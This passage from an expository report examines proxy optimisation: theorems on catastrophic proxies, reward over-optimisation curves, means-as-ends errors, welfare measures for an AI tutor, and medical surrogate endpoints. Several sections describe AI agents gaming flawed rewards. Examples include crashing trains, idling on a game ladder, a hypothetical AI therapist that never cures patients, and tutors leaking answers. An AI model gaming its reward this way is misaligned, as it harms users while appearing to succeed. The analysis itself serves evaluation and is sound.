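A proxy that agrees with human values nearly everywhere might avoid these results. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how close the agreement has to be. The paper defines a proxy as catastrophic if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as optimising power grows without limit, whatever the optimisation method and starting distribution over states.

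Their simplest proxy condition applies to a world with finitely many states, and it allows the proxy to give the wrong value to at most a fraction β of them. In one example, an AI agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting worth 0 causes a crash. A proxy could copy the first three values and give the crash 1.0. It would meet the condition if β were 1/4, because it would be wrong about only one state in four, but an agent that maximised it would crash the trains.

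More generally, if people regard no state as perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it gives the wrong value to only one state. With 20 switches, a proxy could be right about all but one of more than a million settings and still be catastrophic. If people regard several states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of those too, so a proxy can be wrong about somewhat more states without being catastrophic.

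Cross and colleagues consider a continuous world and assume that the proxy differs from human value by more than α with probability less than β. They prove that catastrophic proxies exist however small α and β are. One such proxy is roughly the human value function with a spike added at the worst state, thin enough that a random sample almost never lands on it.

Their remaining condition is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The proxy rises with every feature people care about but may trade the features off at the wrong rates. How bad the outcome can be depends on the worst state on the frontier, the set of states where no feature can rise unless another falls. In Neth's example, a developer who maximised 19x + y would end up at (4.25, 0), although this proxy includes both features. But only a very lopsided proxy leads there. Maximising 4x + y leads to (4, 2), where utility is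 6, not far below the best possible 6.64.

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They regard the spiked function as unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict condition to be well aligned. But the theorems show that a proxy's accuracy on randomly sampled cases can't guarantee a good result under unlimited optimisation, because the optimiser may select a case that the sample missed.

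### How errors grow with optimisation

Real training has limits. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the trained model's answers, the logarithm of how much more likely it is than the original model to give each one. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate what happens when the reward is wrong. If λ is the weight of the penalty, ideal training gives each answer y a probability proportional to

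π_base(y) · e^(r̃(y)/λ)

Here π_base(y) is the answer's probability under the original model and r̃(y) is its proxy reward. A "gold" reward r* captures the user's preferences perfectly, and the proxy's error is N = r̃ − r*. The loss in gold reward from training on the proxy depends on e^(N/λ), so an error of the same size does more damage when the penalty is weaker (smaller λ).

For example, suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores that answer 1 point higher than all the others, which it scores equally. With this same error in the reward model, the trained model gives the bad answer about once in 3,700 attempts when λ is 1, about once in 180 when λ is 0.25, and more than two-thirds of the time when λ is 0.1.

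Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, if both rewards are bounded, the loss is at most the product of a constant, the spread of the gold reward, and the typical size of N on the original model's answers. Accuracy on ordinary answers therefore gives some protection. This is compatible with the result of Cross and colleagues because they let optimising power grow without limit, whereas a fixed penalty stops the model from putting all its probability on a very rare answer. The constant depends on λ, so accuracy that is good enough for light training may not be good enough for heavy training.

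Monteiro Paes and colleagues also find that averaging many reward models reduces the loss, but their result assumes that the models' errors cancel out. If raters consistently prefer flattering answers, reward models trained on their choices will tend to make the same error. The researchers leave this kind of systematic bias to future work.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall directly in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. They could not afford enough human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised an assistant against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

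They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, where the assistant writes n answers and the proxy picks one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original assistant, these formulas fitted the gold reward R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The size of α determines how steeply the reward rises at first, and β determines how soon it turns down. For best-of-n, the formula puts the peak at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still fit data up to n = 60,000, which is a good test of a fitted curve.

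Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty acted like stopping early. It kept the assistant from moving as far from its starting point but didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

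The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's verdicts replacing the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

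√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and they trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on the results. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that once K has passed roughly log M, further optimisation brings no more gain and risks doing harm. More data helps, but very slowly. When data is the limit, doubling the attainable gain means raising M to the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

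All these experiments use a model's score or verdict as the "truth", so the curves don't measure human welfare. The set-ups with a gold reward model also make the proxy's task easier in one respect, because the same gold model labels the proxy's training data and later scores the result. With human raters, more comparisons can help the proxy match the raters' choices, but they don't make those choices a better guide to welfare.

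### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A proxy can also fail by rewarding a step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an attempt to move to the intermediate state succeeds with a small probability ε. The intermediate state has a reward of −1, and from there the agent can either stay indefinitely or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state.

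Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round trip on average and collects a reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it gives a reward of 5 because that state leads to the goal. Always moving on then yields a proxy reward of about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields 5. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay there forever and receive a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

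Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even a slight mixing of means and ends produces the worst outcome if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They find that the environment is vulnerable because the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often and can easily return to states that help it get there but have low reward themselves.

People often choose something because of what it leads to, but the standard method for learning a reward from their choices treats each choice as a sign that the thing chosen is rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues show that, under one model of how people choose, a reward learned from comparisons of single steps will reflect only how promising each state is, even with unlimited data.

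In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to fetching a key. In one experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Reaching the top is usually a sign of progress when players are trying to finish the level, but it stops being one when an agent is trained to be at the top.

Marklund and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of an AI therapist treating obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists treat the disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute and then for longer and longer. An AI therapist trained on choices between therapy transcripts might earn reward for each short success and never build up to the longer ones, particularly because a cured patient stops coming and so brings no further reward. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues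 say their strict definition of mixing means and ends probably won't fit real systems exactly. But the AI therapist resembles a tutor that gets credit for correct practice answers, which matter mainly as a step towards lasting skill.

### The range a test has to cover

Developers must therefore test a bridge assumption over the full range of optimisation that the system will apply. In Neth's example, a test that raised x from 3 to 3.58 would correctly find a benefit of 0.58, but this would not support raising x to 4.25. Testing only the two ends can also mislead. If the system starts at (2, 2), comparing the start with the finish shows a gain of 0.25 but misses the intermediate state where the gain was 2. A good test includes intermediate levels as well as the highest level the developer plans to use.

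The developer also has to say how much optimisation a level represents. KL divergence is a poor unit for comparing methods, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward, though they still didn't match exactly. So it makes sense to state the tested range in terms of proxy reward and name the training method. If the developer later pushes the proxy higher or changes the method, the earlier test no longer covers the system in use.

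## Stating the claim for one domain and choosing a welfare measure

A developer has to write down eight items, including the range of optimisation, before anyone can test a bridge assumption. If the other seven stay vague, the developer can explain away almost any bad result by saying, for example, that the exam came too early, the pupils were the wrong age, or the fall in marks was too small to matter.

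A tutoring firm might fill in the eight items as follows, with made-up numbers:

| Item | Entry for the tutoring assistant |
|---|---|
| Domain and users | Algebra homework for pupils aged 13 and 14, counting everyone in a class that has the tutor, even those who rarely open it |
| Proxy | Share of practice problems that pupils solve after a conversation with the tutor |
| Welfare measure | Marks out of 40 in an algebra exam that pupils sit without help, on problems they haven't seen |
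| Time horizon | Eight weeks after the last tutoring session |
| Class of interventions | Changes to the tutor's training reward or instructions, but not new subjects, prices or study reminders |
| Range of optimisation | Practice scores from 60% (today's tutor) to 80%, reached by reinforcement learning, with a version at 70% in between |
| Smallest harm that matters | A fall of 1 mark on average, or of 2 marks among the weakest quarter of pupils |
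| Result that counts as failure | For either step, 60% to 70% or 70% to 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the average change in marks lies wholly below +0.5 |

The firm should also state the view of welfare behind the measure, which here is that lasting skill in mathematics is part of what makes a pupil's life go well.

Several entries prevent specific mistakes. Pupils who give up on a bad tutor are probably the ones it served worst, so leaving them out would make the tutor look better than it is. The class of interventions matters because practice scores can rise for different reasons. Study reminders might raise both practice scores and exam marks by getting pupils to work more, but the firm would not learn from this what happens when training changes the tutor's hints.

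The confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data. In this example half a mark is the smallest gain the firm would call a benefit. One step of the test could come out in any of these ways:

| Average change in marks (95% interval) | Verdict on the step |
|---|---|
| +1.8 (+0.6 to +3.0) | The claim holds |
| +0.1 (−0.2 to +0.4) | The claim fails, because practice scores rose and learning hardly did |
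| +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.4) | Undecided, and a harm that matters is still possible |
| −1.5 (−2.5 to −0.5) | The claim fails, and pupils are worse off |

A change of +0.1 harms pupils little, if at all, but it still counts against a claim that a higher proxy raises welfare. A firm that tests too few pupils gets a wide interval, like the one around +0.4, and it would be wrong to report that as a finding of no harm.

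### The drug regulator's "context of use"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for a similar statement about biomarkers, which are measurable signs in the body such as the size of an organ. It qualifies a biomarker only for a specific "context of use", which, according to FDA's *Context of Use*, combines the type of biomarker with its intended use in developing drugs. Each application should cover a single context. One published example is a safety biomarker for detecting sudden drug-induced changes in the kidney tubules of male rats, so the statement includes even the species and sex.

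FDA's *Context of Use Transcript* illustrates the idea with total kidney volume in people with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition. The FDA has qualified this measurement, together with the patient's age and a test of kidney function, for selecting patients for trials. The qualification covers only that use, so it doesn't follow that any drug that shrinks the kidneys makes patients better off. Similarly, a school might safely use practice scores to find struggling pupils, even if training a tutor to raise those scores would do harm.

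The context of use also determines how much evidence the FDA wants. An applicant with limited data can start with a limited context and apply for a broader one as the evidence grows. A tutoring firm could do the same by testing the step from 60% to 70% in one year group before it claims anything about 80% or about older pupils. The FDA's list of common faults in applications includes naming several contexts at once and failing to define the patients, and a company that says its assistant "helps people learn" makes both mistakes.

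### Validity as an argument

The other model comes from educational testing. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) reports that the profession's standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Under this definition, a test's validity depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. For example, a spelling test may be a good basis for choosing next week's word list but a poor one for choosing a school.

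Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, turned this into a procedure with two steps. The tester first writes out the whole argument that leads from people's answers to a decision, including its assumptions, and then checks whether each part is plausible. Kane distinguishes four kinds of inference, and for the practice score they might run as follows:

- *Scoring.* The software marks the answers correctly, for example by accepting 3/6 for 1/2.
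- *Generalisation.* A pupil's score on these 20 problems is close to what the pupil would get on other problems of the same kind, under the same conditions.
- *Extrapolation.* Success in practice reflects skill that the pupil has when the tutor is switched off.
- *Decision.* Acting on the score, in this case by training the tutor to raise it, leaves pupils better off.

When a tutor leaks solutions, the argument fails at the extrapolation step. The scoring is still sound, and the pupils would probably do just as well on another 20 problems. A different tutor might give pupils real skill but cause them to lose sleep, in which case only the decision would be mistaken. Writing out the steps helps the firm see where to look for evidence, since a better marking scheme, for instance, would fix neither fault.

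The last inference needs evidence about what would have happened otherwise, as does an older use of tests. Some school-readiness tests are meant to identify children who would benefit from waiting a year before they start school. The tester has to show that low scorers who wait do better than they would have done by starting on time, not just that low scorers tend to do badly at school. A correlation between practice scores and exam marks is insufficient for the same reason.

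Bolder claims also need more evidence. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, apply this to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. They conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The score gives weaker support to the claim that the model can answer questions across the sciences, and largely fails to support a claim of general graduate-level reasoning. A claim that the model is good for its users is bolder still. Salaudeen and colleagues want developers in areas such as health care to state, before release, which claims their evaluations are meant to support and why the evidence is good enough. Their guide concentrates on capabilities, so a developer who follows it still has to specify a time horizon and the smallest harm of interest.

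### Four kinds of welfare measure

The welfare measure is the part of the claim that takes the most judgement. A developer can ask people about their lives as a whole, ask how they feel at the moment, record an outcome in the domain, or ask them later whether the product was good for them.

*Life satisfaction* is usually a rating from 0 to 10 of one's life as a whole. It is a broad measure, so pupils can take into account harms from the tutor that no researcher has thought of. But the ratings are only moderately stable. In a 2008 study, Alan Krueger and David Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart, and the two sets of life-satisfaction answers correlated at 0.59. Few of the women's lives can have changed much in two weeks, so much of the variation was probably noise. In a randomised comparison, this noise doesn't favour either version of the tutor, but it means the firm needs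 more pupils.

The measure's breadth is also its main weakness here. An algebra tutor is a small part of a 14-year-old's life compared with friends, family and health. Even a very good or fairly harmful tutor might change life satisfaction too little to detect. Finding no change in life satisfaction would therefore be weak evidence that the tutor is harmless.

*Momentary mood* is measured by asking people how they feel at random times of day, or by having them go through yesterday hour by hour. It suits a hedonist, and it depends less on memory than a judgement about one's whole life. In Krueger and Schkade's study, good feelings minus bad ones, weighted by how long they lasted, correlated at 0.64 across the two weeks, so mood was about as stable as life satisfaction. Mood can mislead when used to judge a tutor. Being stuck on a problem is unpleasant, so a tutor that made every pupil feel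 clever by handing out answers might score very well. The result also depends on which feelings the scale includes, as Alexandrova and Haybron's example of a mood scale without joy or anxiety showed.

*Domain outcomes* include marks in an unaided exam, or whether a patient has recovered. They are the measures closest to the product's purpose, so a real effect is easier to detect. A firm can check their reliability by giving pupils two versions of the exam, or by having two clinicians assess the same patient. Examiners also mark everybody's answers by the same scheme. But an exam measures only one good thing in a pupil's life, and sometimes only part of it. A tutor could raise marks by drilling pupils in the question types that usually come up. In medicine, a scan may show that a patient's bone has healed when they still can't climb the stairs, which is what they wanted to be able to do.

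*Considered judgement after the fact* means asking people, some time later and with the results in front of them, whether they are glad they used the product. It comes closest to the view that welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences. It would capture the regret Mara feels every morning about her late-night videos. But people don't see what would have happened without the product. A pupil who passes may thank the tutor for a result she would have got anyway, and someone who has put 60 hours into a product has a motive to believe the hours were worth it. Reliability is likely to vary a great deal with the wording and the delay, so a firm should first test its own question on a small group.

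The firm can reduce some of these faults by showing each pupil her exam marks and hours of use before asking for her judgement. It can also compare the answers of pupils who had different versions, so that no pupil has to imagine how her life would have gone with another version.

For the algebra tutor, the unaided exam is the best main measure, because the tutor exists to teach algebra and the exam can detect a modest effect. Hours of sleep and a considered judgement are good secondary measures, since they could reveal harms that the exam would miss. For a companion chatbot, these two might be the main measures instead, because there is no obvious test of whether someone has become less lonely.

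### What a rating of 7 means

Life satisfaction, mood and considered judgement all depend on rating scales, which people use differently. One pupil never gives more than a 7, while another gives an ordinary day a 9. In a 2023 working paper, *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Heffetz and co-authors gave about 3,350 online workers "calibration questions", which are designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, so that differences in the answers reflect differences in scale use. They found large differences, which varied with respondents' demographic characteristics, and adjusting for them changed some standard results.

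Random assignment removes much of the bias from differences in how people use the rating scale, because habitual low scorers end up in both groups in similar numbers. It doesn't remove the bias if the product itself changes how people use the scale. For example, a tutor that introduces pupils to harder mathematics may lead them to rate their own ability lower even as it grows.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raise a deeper objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). A scale with the answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" ranks people, but nobody knows how far apart the answers are. Suppose that out of 100 pupils with the old tutor, 20 give the lowest answer, 60 the middle one and 20 the highest. With the new tutor, the numbers are 30, 35 and 35. If the answers count as 0, 1 and 2, the new tutor has the higher average, 1.05 to 1.00. If the same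 answers count as 0, 3 and 4, the old tutor does, 2.60 to 2.45.

A common remedy is to assume that happiness follows a bell curve behind the answers. Bond and Lang show that this doesn't settle the matter. Say a group has mean m and standard deviation s. If we replace every level of happiness h by e^(ch), with c above 0, everyone stays in the same order, but the group's average becomes

e^(cm + c²s²/2)

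The spread is multiplied by c² and the mean only by c, so a large enough c puts the group with more spread ahead, whatever the means were. If that group was already ahead, replacing h with −e^(−ch) puts it behind. The ranking of the two averages can therefore be reversed unless the spreads are exactly equal. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results with transformations they considered plausible.

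This is a serious problem for small differences, but ratings can still be useful. In the example with the two tutors, the result flips only if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 1.5 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". A firm can calculate and publish that figure so that readers can judge whether such an uneven scale is likely. The figure is a rough guide, because people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. Exam marks can have a similar problem, since the step from 10 to 11 marks may not represent as much learning as the step from 35 to 36.

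Ratings can also return toward their earlier level after a change because people get used to it. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than 22 other people, but the sample was tiny and the researchers questioned the winners only after their win. Later work found that adaptation is far from universal. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in two national surveys for years before and after they became disabled, and found that their satisfaction dropped and recovered little.

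A survey taken late in a product test may miss a loss because people have adjusted to it. Pupils who can no longer start a problem alone may be upset in October but no longer mind by June. A hedonist can say that the harm is over by then, while someone who values skill for its own sake will say that it has become permanent. An exam would detect the lost skill, but a satisfaction survey would not. Measuring both early and late helps distinguish an effect that fades from one that people have stopped noticing.

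### The Human Impact Scorecard

*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) proposes the Human Impact Scorecard, a procedure developers could use to choose among imperfect welfare measures. It starts from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which describes well-being in terms of what people are actually able to do and be. The paper lists twelve capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others and play. The user identifies the goals of the system's domain, picks the capabilities that best match them, and then looks for established metrics for each capability. For education, the paper suggests that the relevant capabilities include functional literacy, economic opportunity and the ability to reason about the good life.

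To use the scorecard, a buyer has to name the goods at stake, and can then compare two products without reducing everything to one number. Jenkins and Nericcio intend it to take a non-expert no more than a few hours. They also say that the decision still takes judgement once the analysis is done.

Its main weakness is how it narrows the list. Jenkins and Nericcio find a domain's goals by talking to practitioners and by looking at what people in the field praise themselves for in places like advertisements and award ceremonies. This is a sensible way to find out what a product is supposed to achieve, but harms often fall outside those goals. No teacher would name sleep as an aim of algebra homework, so a scorecard for the tutor could easily leave it out.

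Their health-care example has this problem. A hospital is choosing between two systems that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from scans. For both vendors, the scorecard lists the effects of a missed case as a loss of 2 quality-adjusted life years, a 12% drop in treatment success and 6 hours of staff time, and the effect of a false alarm as 3 hours of staff time. Over-treatment was one of the hospital's original worries about false alarms, but the card leaves out its effect on the patient. Since each type of error has the same listed effects for both vendors, the choice depends on how many errors each system makes, which the card also leaves out.

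The case studies are lightly fictionalised, so they illustrate the method but aren't evidence about any real product. More importantly, the scorecard doesn't require a firm to specify a comparison group or a result that would count as failure. A firm could use the full list of twelve capabilities to look for possible side effects, then put the measures it chooses into a statement like the tutor's.

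One expert whom Jenkins and Nericcio interviewed suggested that developers with reliable numerical criteria for moral concerns could also write them into the function that a system maximises or minimises. But a welfare measure can check a proxy only while developers keep it out of training. If the tutoring firm trained its system to maximise exam marks, the marks would become the new proxy, prone to the same failures as any other, and the firm would need a different measure to check them.

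### Agreement among experts

Another procedure is to have experts decide what a system should be achieving. It comes from research on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that makes controlled changes to a system's output, such as changes to its format, to find out whether its score reflects content or a weakness in the evaluator. To detect such gaming, a researcher needs some idea of the true objective. An earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), explains how the team chose one.

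Three researchers in reinforcement learning and two people from industry each proposed a true objective for every test environment. They then went through three rounds of a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals, give written reasons and rate again. An objective passed if at least 80% of them rated its relevance 4 or 5 out of 5, which with five experts means four. The team also required a Cohen's κ above 0.7. This statistic compares the observed rate of agreement p_o with the rate p_e expected by chance:

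κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

If raters would agree half the time by chance, κ reaches 0.7 when they agree 85% of the time. For the simulated applications, such as a recommendation system, the experts also role-played as users, developers and business stakeholders to look for conflicts.

This works well enough for a video game, where the objective is to finish the game and experts know what that involves. The team's other objectives were energy efficiency for simulated robots and business metrics such as the conversion rate, the share of visitors who go on to buy. A purchase is closer to a shop's goal than a click is, but a bridge assumption would have to establish that it is also good for the buyer. No real buyers took part, and an engineer playing a shopper can report only what they imagine a buyer would experience.

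High agreement among experts doesn't fix this, because people with the same training tend to share the same blind spots. The choice of objective also affects later steps, such as evaluating detectors. Shihab and colleagues report that their detectors reached 78.4% precision, meaning that human experts had also labelled about four in five of the flagged episodes as reward hacking. If the experts had the wrong objective in mind, a detector could match their labels perfectly and still miss what was happening to users.

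Experts are better placed to answer narrower questions. Teachers can say whether an exam covers the syllabus, and sleep researchers can say how much lost sleep affects a teenager. Pupils are the people to ask whether they value what the exam measures and whether the tutor improved it.

### Short-term markers of flourishing

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They want long-running studies that track people's mood, loneliness, autonomy, skill and resilience. Because such data take time to gather and are hard to collect on a large scale, they also want short-term measures that predict long-term flourishing. Their leading candidates come from self-determination theory, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's psychological theory that people have basic needs for autonomy (acting from their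 own choice), competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (being connected to others). An immediate change in a user's sense of these three would serve as a proxy for later well-being.

The markers are more promising than clicks because many people would count autonomy, skill and close relationships as parts of a good life. But the proposal still assumes that raising a user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness this week makes the user's life go better in a year or two. *Positive Alignment* gives reasons to try the markers but doesn't test whether changes an AI system causes in them predict later flourishing.

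People can feel competent, connected or in control of their choices when they are not. A pupil whose tutor supplies the answers may feel more competent every day and then do badly in the exam. A companion chatbot may give a lonely man a sense of connection tonight but, over the following year, take up evenings when he might have made friends. A feed can leave people feeling that they chose every video, even though the feed selected them. An AI system trained to produce these feelings could widen the gap between how people feel and how they are actually doing.

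Good correlations at each link don't guarantee one for the whole chain. Suppose a chatbot's user ratings correlate at 0.7 with a sense of relatedness, and relatedness correlates at 0.7 with well-being a year later. The correlation between ratings and later well-being can then be as low as

0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02

which is effectively nothing. And even a strong correlation wouldn't show what happens when a developer trains the chatbot to raise its ratings.

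Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest tracking "scaffolded success", where the system helps a user complete a task and build the skills to do it alone later. This is a better short-term measure for a tutor, provided the firm watches pupils work alone. For example, it could give pupils a ten-minute quiz the day after each session, with the tutor switched off. Pupils who only feel competent would struggle to pass, though the quiz still can't show whether the skill lasts until the exam.

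To test any of these markers, a developer has to make changes that move it, then check whether later outcomes moved in the same direction. Until someone has done that for a given kind of product, the markers can give early warning of trouble, but a rise in them isn't evidence of lasting benefit. The faster feedback loops that Laukkonen and colleagues hope for make the test more urgent, because a marker that developers optimise every week is a proxy like any other.

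### Who chooses, and when

A firm that sells a product gains from an easy test, so it shouldn't have the final say over the welfare measure. Jenkins and Nericcio point out a similar weakness in algorithmic impact assessments, the questionnaires developers complete about the risks of their own systems. The assessments depend on the developer's good faith and don't guarantee that the people affected have any input.

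The people whose lives are at stake should have the first say in what matters, which fits Laukkonen and colleagues' view that users and communities should decide what a system aims at. For a school tutor, that means pupils and their parents, with teachers speaking for pupils who don't use it but share a classroom with those who do. Specialists can then say which instruments measure those things reliably, and the firm knows what is practical and what it costs. Someone who doesn't profit from the release, such as a school authority or an independent research group, should approve the smallest harm and the failing result.

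These people won't always agree. Parents may care most about marks and pupils about stress. The firm can then name both measures and say in advance whether the tutor has to pass on both or just one. Requiring both protects pupils better, since a useless tutor is more likely to pass by luck if either one is enough.

Fixing the measure before anyone sees results reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a benefit. Suppose a change to the tutor has no effect, and the firm looks at ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the firm reports only that measure, the result will look sound to readers. Real measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but it rises if the firm can also choose among dates, age groups and cut-offs.

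Freedom to choose a conception of welfare after seeing the results is just as dangerous. A video company that saw pleasure go up and sleep go down could claim that it had always equated welfare with pleasure, and if the results were reversed, it could emphasize health instead. Neither position is absurd, so critics would find it hard to prove bad faith. The company can prevent this by lodging a dated statement of its conception of welfare with someone outside the company before it sees the results.

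After fixing the measure, the firm can still replace it if, for example, a school cancels the exam, as long as it chooses the replacement before it sees any outcomes and records the change. It can also look at other measures once the results are in. If pupils turn out to have slept badly, the firm should take that seriously and name sleep as a measure in its next test. But it can't use a measure it discovered afterwards to defend a claim that has failed.

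## How medicine tests whether a substitute outcome can be trusted

Medical researchers have long experience with stand-in measures because the outcomes that matter most to patients are often slow to appear. A trial that waits for deaths or kidney failure may need thousands of people and many years. Researchers therefore often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and infer the benefit to patients from it. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, report that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. They add that such trials tend to be too small and short to give much information about harms.

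### The arrhythmia trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Fleming and DeMets (1996) report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that these irregular rhythms were associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. More than 200,000 Americans a year came to take such drugs before any trial had tested whether they reduced deaths.

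The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this directly. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed that patient's extra beats. The treatment had therefore already improved the surrogate in everyone they compared.

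The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent sudden deaths, but 43 patients taking them died suddenly, compared with 16 on placebo.

The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, in patients at higher risk. The researchers stopped that part early too because too many patients on moricizine died of cardiac causes in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit was unlikely (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

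### How a good correlate can mislead

A small example shows how a drug can improve a surrogate and still harm everyone who takes it. Let higher numbers be better for both the surrogate and the outcome, and suppose that

outcome = 0.5 × surrogate − 0.8 × treatment

where treatment is 1 for patients who get the drug and 0 for the rest. The drug also raises each patient's surrogate by 1.

| Patient | Surrogate without drug | Outcome without drug | Surrogate with drug | Outcome with drug |
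|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.7 |
| B | 4 | 2.0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| C | 6 | 3.0 | 7 | 2.7 |

The surrogate predicts the outcome perfectly among both untreated and treated patients, and the correlation across all six pairs of numbers is still 0.89. But the drug lowers every patient's outcome by 0.3, because it raises the outcome by 0.5 through the surrogate and lowers it by 0.8 through another route.

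Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways it can arise, including a direct harmful effect like the −0.8. Fleming and DeMets consider such unintended and unexpected effects the most important reason that surrogates fail. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, in which cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality rose by 1%.

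The paradox can also arise when something else drives both the surrogate and the outcome. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, give the example of pregnant women with HIV. Women with higher counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are less likely to pass on the infection because both the count and the risk depend on how much virus is in the blood, so a drug that briefly raised the count would not protect the baby.

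A treatment may also improve the surrogate in people whose outcomes don't depend on it. Suppose a drug raises the surrogate by 3 in half the patients, whose outcomes stay the same, and lowers it by 1 in the other half, whose outcomes fall by 1 as a result. The average surrogate then rises by 1 while the average outcome falls by 0.5.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's suggestion to ask whether each of these three things might be happening. The surrogate deserves more trust if the answer is "probably not" each time. This check relies on judgement, and informed people would probably have given those reassuring answers in the arrhythmia case.

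Surrogates can also miss benefits. In a trial of interferon for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, the drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measures that researchers had considered using as the outcome instead. Fleming and Powers point out that a trial based on those measures would have been smaller and shorter but would have missed the benefit.

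### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Prentice himself called this "rather restrictive". Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem (2026), in *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials*, set out the four conditions that researchers use to check it:

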